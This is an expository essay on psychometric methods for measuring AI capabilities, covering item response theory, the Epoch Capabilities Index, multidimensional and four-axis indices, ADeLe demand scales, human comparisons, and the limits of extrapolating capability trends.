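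Item response theory estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the usual version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two and follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. The curve's slope sets how quickly the chance changes with the gap. The Rasch model, which some researchers prefer to Mokken's scale, gives every question the same slope.

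Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this method to AI by treating a whole benchmark as if it were one question. Their equation is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. The calculation finds the values of all three that best match the known scores, without using the model's release date or the amount of computing power that went into it. The current index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

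The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. Its *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
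| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models well if their capability is close to its difficulty, but models far above that level all score near the top and models far below it all score near the bottom. A shallow benchmark like WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a wider range of capability.

The two curves cross, so WeirdML is the easier benchmark for a model at 140 and ARC-AGI is the easier one for a model at 150. The index can therefore put models in a single order without putting benchmarks in an order that holds for every model. In Mokken's terms, it assumes monotone homogeneity but not double monotonicity. A capability ladder needs double monotonicity, so even a perfect ranking of models would not show that the ladder's levels come in one order.

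The equation makes the strong assumption that if one model has a higher C than another, its expected score is higher on every benchmark. Any win by the weaker model therefore counts as error.

Ho and colleagues checked how large these errors were. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The equation accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. That is a good fit for a single number, but the percentages somewhat overstate it because the researchers had used the same scores to estimate each model's capability.

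Some of the equation's errors differed by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. This resembles Claudiness, and Ho and colleagues took it as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things. They acknowledge that a single number can't cleanly capture capability and chose one mainly for simplicity. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four.

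The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, just as splitting a task can change a system's level under DeepMind's rule. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low even if it is very capable in its field.

A harder test of a single scale is whether it can predict scores on a benchmark that wasn't used to build it. Zhu tried this with four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. He predicted models' scores on each from their results on the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those results accounted for 77% of the variance, and a version with three factors accounted for 81%. The gain was small but larger than chance would explain, and it also appeared on most of the other benchmarks. It disappeared with prediction methods based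 on decision trees, though these were less accurate overall. A single number therefore contains most of the information that helps predict a new score, but probably not all of it.

### Pairs that two tests rank in opposite orders

A correlation of 0.7 or 0.9 sounds high, but it leaves room for many reversals. If scores on two tests follow a bell curve (more exactly, a joint normal distribution) and have a correlation of r, the share of pairs of models that the tests rank in opposite orders is:

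arccos(r) ÷ π

Two tests with correlation r can be drawn as arrows separated by an angle whose cosine is r. The difference between two randomly chosen models is then an arrow pointing in a random direction, and the first model scores higher on a test if this arrow is within 90 degrees of the test's arrow. The tests rank the models in opposite order if the random arrow is within 90 degrees of only one test's arrow. The chance of this is the angle between the tests divided by 180 degrees. At r = 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees, so the chance is about 14%.

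The last column below gives the chance that one model leads on every test in a set of ten. It extends the earlier figures, for correlations of 0 and 0.5, to higher correlations.

| Correlation between any two tests | Pairs that two tests rank oppositely | Pairs in which one model leads on all ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 61% |

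By this calculation, given Epoch's median correlations, two benchmarks from different categories rank about a quarter of pairs of models in opposite orders, and two from the same category about a fifth. Zhu's simple average would put roughly one pair in six in the wrong order on a benchmark left out of the average. So a general factor can account for three-quarters of the variance while many pairs of models still have no clear ranking. Some of these reversals come from measurement error rather than real differences in ability, so the models' true abilities probably fit a single order somewhat better than their scores do.

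Reversals are most common between models that are close together on the scale. Almost any benchmark would rank GPT-5 above GPT-2, but buyers and regulators usually need to compare the leading models of the day. In late 2025, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another on Ho and colleagues' original scale. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap between first and tenth was about four months of progress.

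*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) found that the choice of benchmarks can easily change which model ranks first. Across 500 random splits of 12 benchmarks into two sets of six, the two sets had different winners 92% of the time, and on average nearly three of the top five models changed. Ranking many closely matched models for first place is an extreme case, but it gets the most attention.

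Two models with the same benchmark score may have answered different questions correctly. AI models fall well short of a perfect cumulative scale, on which the best model would answer every question that any weaker model could. On such a scale, consulting the weaker models would not reduce errors. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks and calculated, after correcting for lucky answers, that always picking the best model for each question would cut errors by 54% compared with using each benchmark's top model alone at the same cost.

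### Models from different years

The correlation between two tests depends on which models take them. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and a part specific to the test, and that across all the models of the past several years, general ability has a variance of 9 and each specific part has a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests is then 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models from a single year, general ability varies less, say with a variance of 1, while the specific parts vary as much as before. The correlation between the same two tests falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, and the share of model pairs that they rank in opposite order rises from 14% to 33%.

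In Epoch AI's data, the range of models covered differs greatly between benchmarks. The data for METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models so far apart will rank in much the same order on nearly any test. The data for Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark, cover only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

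Wang measured the effect using effective dimensionality, which is 1 if a single component captures all the variance and equals the number of benchmarks if they are unrelated. It was 2.11 for 295 models on 12 benchmarks, but 4.80 for the top half of those models. On another leaderboard, with six benchmarks, it rose from 1.88 to 2.86. Selecting models by their average score removes much of the spread in general ability, so differences between specific abilities account for more of the remaining spread. The increase is therefore not evidence that stronger models are more specialized.

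Another approach is to keep all the models but remove the trend over time. An analyst estimates the typical score on each benchmark for models of each date, then studies how far each model is above or below it. When Zhu did this, the first factor's share of the variance the benchmarks shared fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the data are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of more than 30 percentage points. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a similar drop for 19 models on five benchmarks, from 90% of the total variance to 77%.

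Whether to remove the trend depends on the purpose of the scale. The trend reflects real progress in later models, so someone who wants to follow AI over a decade should keep it. It doesn't help a buyer choose between models released in the same month. For that choice, the relevant correlations are those with the trend removed, which are lower.

Model size can also inflate the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, using data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, but it closely followed the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Zhu reports that the average correlation in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part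 of each score that size predicted.

Developers choose a model's size, whereas tests are meant to measure its capabilities. Kearns therefore proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities and these determine test scores, with some measurement error. Allowing for its complexity, the structured model fitted the results better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method that relates capabilities to scores but ignores measurement error. This is a good reason not to interpret a large first factor as a measure of intelligence. But if larger models are better at nearly everything, a scale that mostly reflects size can still rank models well.

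### Reasoning models and the first component

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as AI developers changed their methods. He sorted models by release date into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis for each. All the models had scores on the same four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
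|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his account, developers at first improved their models in the same way, by training bigger ones on more data, so all abilities rose together. The general factor then weakened as companies specialized and began releasing reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

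The last row gives this argument little support because it covers only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would capture roughly 60% of the variance by chance, which is close to the 64% Krakauer found. He accepts that no statistical test is possible with so few models and calls the result suggestive.

The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is better supported but still compares eight models with seven. The tests may also explain part of it. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and largely noise, which lowers correlations even if abilities are as closely linked as before. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks. Zhu's data from July 2026, well after reasoning models had become common, still have a first component of 79%. That figure pools models from different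 dates, so it doesn't rule out a decline within each period, but it does show that the general factor has not disappeared.

Krakauer also claims that, apart from the general factor, abilities trade off against one another. After he removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But removing that component would produce an average correlation of about −1/4 even if no ability came at the expense of another. The component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others.

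Two of the remaining correlations were clearly positive. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53). These are better evidence of narrower groups of abilities, though they come from only 19 models.

### Deep and contingent explanations

A strong general factor could have more than one cause. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together there because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of that work.

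AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and, without much further effort, overtook specialized systems at many language tasks.

A third explanation comes from a debate about human intelligence that Krakauer recounts. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests can produce a general factor just by drawing on overlapping skills. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, all equally variable, and each test draws on 70 of them at random. Two tests will share about 49 skills, so the correlation between them will be about 49 ÷ 70 = 0.7. This is close to the figure for AI benchmarks, even though the example includes no general ability. For AI, the shared skills could plausibly include reading instructions and keeping track of several steps.

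The explanations differ in what they predict for abilities nobody has tested. If the scale reflects a deep general ability, a model's position on it should be a good guide to how the model will do on an unfamiliar task. If the scale is contingent on what developers choose to work on, it is a good guide only to those abilities, and the ranking could change when developers' priorities do. If tasks draw on overlapping skills, how well the scale predicts performance on a new task depends on how much that task has in common with the old ones.

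Epoch AI thinks Claudiness slightly favors the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding and agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability governed everything. But training on that data might improve other abilities too, so the spending doesn't settle the question.

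Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models could not have been trained for, then checking whether its scores follow the general factor. A strong correlation would favor the deep world, in which one underlying ability drives scores across benchmarks. This test is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data. People also pay more attention to a new benchmark if the best models do badly on it, which creates a selection effect.

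Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test. They adapted three psychological tests for AI, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a visual pattern. Across ten models, the combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which fits the deep view. The picture version of Raven's matrices alone correlated at only 0.09, but with at most ten models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Models may well have seen similar puzzles in training too, since Raven's matrices have existed since 1938.

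An experiment would provide more direct evidence than any correlation. A developer could train several copies of one model, each on a different ability, and then test them all on abilities that none of the training covered. If the copies also improved on those, the result would favor the deep view, or at least a large overlap in skills. If they improved only on the abilities they were trained on, it would favor the contingent view. To distinguish a single general ability from overlapping skills, the developer could also check whether each kind of training helped all other abilities about equally or mainly helped with similar tasks.

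## Separate scales for separate abilities

A single scale ranks AI models against one another fairly well, but it doesn't work when people are included. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected human scores from published studies. Science and engineering graduates scored 98% on ARC-AGI, where test-takers work out a rule from a few coloured grids. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best models now score about 95%.

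In the Epoch Capabilities Index, higher capability means a higher expected score on every benchmark. The index therefore cannot fit a case where a person beats a model on puzzles but loses to it on science, because each would need a higher capability than the other. Adjusting a benchmark's difficulty or slope does not help, because it changes both expected scores without changing which is higher.

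Uneven abilities are a serious problem for capability ladders, because most ladders define levels by human performance. Suppose Level 1 is the standard of an average person and Level 3 that of an expert. A model that beats experts on science questions but does worse than average people on puzzles reaches Level 3 on one test and falls short of Level 1 on the other. The order is much more reliable among people. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question, since people learn everyday skills long before they specialise. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups. Without this property, a person and a model can get the same score without having the same abilities.

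### How far the two orders disagree

Within one kind of task, the tasks that are harder for people can also be harder for AI models, even when this doesn't hold across different kinds. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave puzzles to 521 people and three AI models. The main set had 100 puzzles, 20 from each of five families. The study measured difficulty for people by how long they took to reach a correct answer, and for models by how much text they generated while reasoning. The table gives the correlations between these measures.

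| Comparison | Within one puzzle family | All 100 puzzles together |
|---|---|---|
| People and models | 0.59 to 0.72 | −0.51 to −0.32 |
| One model and another | 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.88 |

Within a family of puzzles, people and models agreed on which puzzles took more effort about as well as two models did. Across families, the order of effort reversed, mainly because of two kinds of puzzle. Making 24 from four numbers took people the most effort and every model the least, while mazes took models the most effort and people less than average. People and models could solve nearly all of these puzzles, so the reversal is in effort, not ability.

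In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on medical, English and mathematics questions whose difficulty for students was already known. Questions that students found hard were often trivial for the models. The models' predictions of student difficulty had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the real figures. A difficulty ranking based on the models' own right and wrong answers matched the students' ranking even less well. Part of this mismatch may be noise, because difficulty estimates become unreliable when nearly every test-taker gets a question right (*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, 2026).

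Human and model orders of difficulty do not always conflict. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested how well people and models understand deliberately confusing code. Difficulty for reasoning models had a weak positive correlation with difficulty for humans, about 0.24 to 0.30. Models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions showed no significant correlation. A human order of difficulty is therefore a reasonable first guess within one kind of task, but designers need to check it against the models they want to rate.

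### People on the one-axis index

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first tried to put people on Ho and colleagues' single scale by treating groups of people as extra models. When the lab used all 38 benchmarks, average people ranked above experts. Average people had scores mostly on common-sense tests, which count as difficult on this scale because AI models used to fail them, while skilled people from other fields had scores mostly on hard science tests. When the lab filled in some of the missing scores with plausible guesses, most expert groups moved above average people.

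Missing scores therefore explain much of the odd ranking among people, but not the mismatch between people and models, because graduates and models have both taken puzzles and science tests. The lab dealt with this by removing eight benchmarks that people find easy. Average people then scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53, with Gemini 2.5 Pro level with the domain experts. This order is sensible for technical and scientific tests, but it depends on excluding the benchmarks that did not fit it.

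### Compensatory and non-compensatory models

Multidimensional item response theory avoids the problem by giving each test-taker several abilities. The simplest versions combine them by adding or by multiplying. In a compensatory model, they add up:

chance of success = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the test-taker's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the task's loadings (how much it draws on each ability), d is its difficulty, and σ is the logistic curve of ordinary item response theory. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other, as when a visitor can find a shop either by reading a map or by asking the way.

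In a non-compensatory model, the task has a separate difficulty for each ability, b₁ and b₂, and the chances multiply:

chance of success = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Translating a contract requires skill in both languages, so a translator who is excellent in one but very poor in the other will fail. In the next table, every loading is 1 and every difficulty is 0.

| The test-taker's two abilities | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
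|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 99.8% | 91% |
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 and −3 | 50% | 5% |

The two models differ on whether a system can skip a lower level of a ladder. If a higher level's tasks combine abilities in the non-compensatory way, and one of these is the lower level's ability, a system that lacks it will nearly always fail at both levels. If the abilities compensate for each other, the system can fail the lower level and still pass the higher one.

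### The four-axis index

In September 2026 the lab published a compensatory version of the Epoch index with four abilities. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, one per ability, and a minimum score that allows for guessing, such as 25% on a four-option exam. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of one best estimate. The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it.

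| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best models against people, end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (simple visual physics) | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | chemistry and biology tests, GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human group |
| Agentic Capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval | about level with skilled generalists |
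| Legacy QA | older question-answering tests, such as BoolQ | below people, but no current model has taken the main tests |

These positions differ so much that a single statement about whether AI has reached "expert level" would be wrong on at least one axis. They predate GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that models have since improved at unfamiliar puzzles.

Every model since 2023 is above the human groups on the science axis, even models that nobody would have trusted to do research. The lab thinks the tests mostly reward recall across a whole field. On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in the subject scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. A chemist may know one branch very well and still miss questions about the others.

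Four axes predicted scores much better than one. For each version, the lab estimated the probability it would give to each score if that score were left out of the calculation, then added up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total was about 1,000 higher with four axes, roughly 30 times the standard error. Zhu, using data only from AI models, found a much smaller gain from extra factors. The two studies measured the gain differently, but the lab also included people and the tests on which people and models rank in opposite orders, where one axis should do worst.

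The lab had to add two assumptions to get a stable answer. First, it required some groups of people to be at least as good as others on every ability. Domain experts had to match or beat skilled generalists, for example, and a committee had to match or beat its members. It left other pairs unranked, such as top performers and committees of experts, so the nine human groups formed a partial order. Second, it assumed that each new release in a family of models would probably improve on the last, but allowed for exceptions if the data showed otherwise. Without both assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. With three axes, repeated runs still gave different answers even under both assumptions.

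The lab built in the assumption that experts are better than generalists at everything, so the index can't be evidence for it. The index relies so heavily on assumptions because data is scarce. Scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and the average test-taker has about six scores.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed people differently from the other six while fitting the scores just as well. In the six, the best models were about level with skilled generalists at agentic work and above average people in fluid intelligence. In the four, the best models had almost passed every human group at agentic work but were still below average people in fluid intelligence. The lab's projected dates for when models will overtake people shift by months to years depending on which set of runs is used. A human-based ladder depends most on this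 comparison with people, which is the least settled part of the index.

The human scores rest on little data. The 40% that represents skilled generalists on a hard mathematics test comes from one computer science student who did not especially like mathematics. A 90% score on the same test comes from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whom the lab classed as a top performer in its first index and a domain expert in the second. The lab also moved an estimated score of about 90% on MMLU, a broad exam, from "domain expert" to "high school top performer". These choices are defensible, but they change what each human level means.

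Legacy QA is the weakest axis. Developers last ran its eight purest benchmarks on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored about 90%. The axis may reflect the age of the tests more than any ability, and people's lead on it is only over old models.

### Which kind of model fits?

The lab also tried a non-compensatory version, but the calculation never converged. A mixed version converged only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well.

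Huang, Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026). They gave 1,040 planning questions to 11 small language models, each under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning first, and keeping notes in files while searching for a plan. They compared how well different models of ability predicted answers they had held back.

| Model of ability | Correct predictions | Average prediction error (lower is better) |
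|---|---|---|
| One ability | 84.7% | 0.357 |
| Two, compensatory | 84.7% | 0.353 |
| Two, non-compensatory | 86.1% | 0.325 |

A second ability helped noticeably only when weakness in it could hold back the whole answer. The two studies may disagree because Huang and colleagues had data on individual answers, whereas the lab had only overall benchmark scores. If some questions on a benchmark need one ability and others need another, its overall score can look compensatory even though no single question is. The lab's failed calculation is also weak evidence against the non-compensatory model, since the lab had so few scores.

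### ADeLe and the demands of each task

The four-axis index derives its abilities from the scores. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead chose the abilities first and then rated how much of each a question requires. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, spotting relevant information and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each question is also rated separately for how hard the answer is to guess.

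Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and every level has a written description and three examples. GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the agreed ratings of five people.

The levels still refer to people, but only for one ability at a time. In the supplement to the 2026 version in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues define a level by how many people are needed for at least a 95% chance that one of them succeeds. The number is 10 at Level 1, 100 at Level 2 and 1,000 at Level 3. So about 26% of people could meet a Level 1 demand, 3% a Level 2 demand and 0.3% a Level 3 demand.

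To find a system's level on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other. They plot the system's success rate against the demand for that ability and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The system's level is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a level of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding harder questions would lower its average score but should leave this level roughly unchanged.

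The resulting profiles of 15 models did not form a single order. The oldest models scored low on every ability and OpenAI's o1 was among the highest, but the order of the models in between depended on the ability. Very large models had more knowledge, while smaller models trained to reason did better at logic, mathematics and finding relevant information.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a predictor for each model to estimate, from the demand ratings alone, how likely the model was to answer a given question correctly. They scored each predictor by the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

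| Ratings used | New questions, known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 11 broader scales | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

An alternative method, a language model trained on the text of the questions, did equally well on known tasks (0.84) but worse on new ones (0.79). Demand ratings are therefore most valuable for tasks that nobody has tested. Accuracy on new benchmarks is useful but far from perfect, and it fell most for reasoning models, which now lead the field.

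The bottom row shows that three features that are not cognitive abilities account for more than half of the improvement over guessing. Six ratings also predict nearly as well as 19, so good prediction does not show that AI has 18 separate abilities.

A simple formula with no training also worked fairly well. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues turned the gap between the model's level and the question's demand into a chance of success, then combined these chances, along with guessability, using the same family of averages as Fourati. Accuracy was 0.74 with an ordinary average and peaked at 0.76 with one that gives weak abilities somewhat more influence. This small difference is consistent with abilities that partly compensate for one another.

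### What several scales cost

Several scales need far more data than one. A test with one question for every combination of six levels on 19 dimensions would need 6^19 questions, or about 600 trillion. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by studying one scale at a time, but the estimate for each scale then depends on which other demands its questions include. Some scales also have few questions, and the one for understanding other minds has only about 300.

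People also disagree about which scales to use. The lab has four, ADeLe has 18, and *A Definition of AGI* has ten. In *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, the ADeLe Team argues against finding abilities statistically, because the results depend on which models are in the data. If every current model has an ability, or none does, the models don't differ on it and the analysis can't detect it. Scales chosen in advance avoid that problem but depend on the judgment of whoever chooses them. The team thinks the initial choice matters little as long as researchers test how well the scales predict results, but its own evidence suggests that the choice does matter. With the simple formula, two older classifications of tasks reached accuracies of 0.67 and 0.70, compared with 0.76 for ADeLe's scales.

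Scales chosen in advance can also become too easy. The 15 models tested were all released in 2024 or earlier, except for a few small ones from early 2025, and the best of them answered many Level 5 questions correctly. Measuring current models would require harder questions and higher levels.

A list of 18 numbers is harder to explain than one level, but people can choose a system for a particular job without ranking systems overall. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, and the user can see that its level on the second ability is too low. The OECD accepts the drawbacks of several scales and argues that they let policymakers check technology leaders' claims for themselves. It keeps the work manageable by having experts assign the ratings, but this makes the link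 to test results weaker.

### Skipped levels within one ability

Splitting capability into several scales does not guarantee that models will reach the levels of each scale in order. Huang and colleagues found two separate abilities within planning. The first is working out which actions are possible now and what each would lead to, and the second is working out which situations can ever be reached and which steps every successful plan must include. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but barely changed the second. A planning scale that mixed the two could therefore have levels that models skip, at least for small models like the ones they tested.

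Gaps in ability can be even more specific. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on puzzles that required finding words that met spelling rules. The models missed "data", "toon" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although these words were easy for people and clearly in the models' vocabulary.

Even within one scale, chance alone can make a system fail an easier task and pass a harder one. Suppose a system's level is 4 and its chance of success follows the standard logistic curve. It will fail about 27% of Level 3 tasks and pass about 27% of Level 5 tasks. Given one task of each, it has a 7% chance of failing the easier and passing the harder. If the curve were three times as steep, that chance would be about 0.2%. In ADeLe's results, the curves were steep for attention and much flatter for knowledge of the social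 sciences, so a system's level predicts its results on individual tasks better for attention.

A scale's levels are truly out of order if the success rate is higher at a higher level than at a lower one. ADeLe's fitted curves cannot show this, because the method forces them to fall, but the raw results can. When Zhou and colleagues looked at questions on which one demand was at least as high as all the others, success fell as that demand rose on every scale except spatial reasoning. The benchmarks covered only a narrow range of spatial questions, so the cause may be the questions rather than the scale. Until someone tests a wider range, a higher spatial level in ADeLe is not good evidence that a task is harder.

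It makes sense to stop splitting abilities when another split no longer improves predictions much. If every task had its own scale, the scales would predict nothing about new tasks. For planning, the stopping point came early, because going from one ability to two brought 85% of the improvement that Huang and colleagues got from going from one to four.

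## Forecasting when levels may arrive out of order

If AI systems can skip levels, a system's current level is not enough to predict which ability it will gain next, or when. Forecasters still rely on levels. They extend an index's trend to estimate when it will reach the value that represents a level. They arrange milestones in sequence and estimate how long each step will take. They also predict when AI will reach levels that require many abilities at once, such as matching top experts at nearly everything.

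### Extending an index to a level

Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies, gives a simple example. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use it to predict when Automated Coder will arrive. They define this as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

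log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This puts Automated Coder in May 2028. The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the exact level required. Using the median requirement of 32 from the group's full model would add less than four months, but a doubling time of ten months would add 21 months.

Skipped levels cause little trouble here because the index and the level both concern coding. They cause more trouble when the index combines many abilities but the level requires a particular one. The index can rise because models improve at mathematics, even if the required ability does not improve. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Hong found that neither did Epoch's own work to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

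### Why a ranking does not give a speed

Anyone who extends a trend has to choose an axis, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that none of the existing ones measures capability itself. His argument, from August, relies on a distinction between three kinds of scale:

- An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like finishing positions in a race.
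- On an interval scale, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C.
- A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another. Seconds and kelvins work this way.

Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but few people would conclude that they are 50% better. The score measures questions answered correctly on a ratio scale, but mathematical ability only on an ordinal one. Lewis thinks AI benchmarks have the same limitation, and can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much.

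The same ranking of models can fit very different trends. Suppose the best model can complete tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in four successive years. If the length keeps doubling, it will reach 64 hours in three more years. If it keeps rising by four hours a year, as it did in the last year, getting there will take 14 years. The models rank in the same order whether we plot hours or their logarithms, so the ranking can't be used to tell which forecast is better.

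A forecaster can extrapolate along an axis without believing that it measures capability, as long as the trend is steady and some value on the axis corresponds to the level being forecast. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks they can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the data far better than a straight line for models released between 2019 and March 2025. Lewis accepts this kind of extrapolation but warns that it doesn't prove the link between the value and the level.

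Showing that progress has doubled in speed, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, requires an interval scale, not just a steady trend. The Epoch index has the form of an interval scale, but its intervals come from the S-shaped curve it uses to link capability to scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the gap between scores of 50% and 88% counts as twice the gap between 27% and 50%. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, it would count as about 1.7 times. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes when they built the index, and each accounted for about 86% or 87% of the variation, which gives little reason to prefer either.

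Lewis considers the shape of the curve a minor problem, since changing it would leave the broad trend intact. He worries more that people design benchmarks to suit current models. Both the Epoch index and METR's measurements started to rise faster in 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models. Around the same time, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where those models are strongest. The two measures may therefore agree because they share a distortion. Lewis calls his evidence for this far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would fit the same data.

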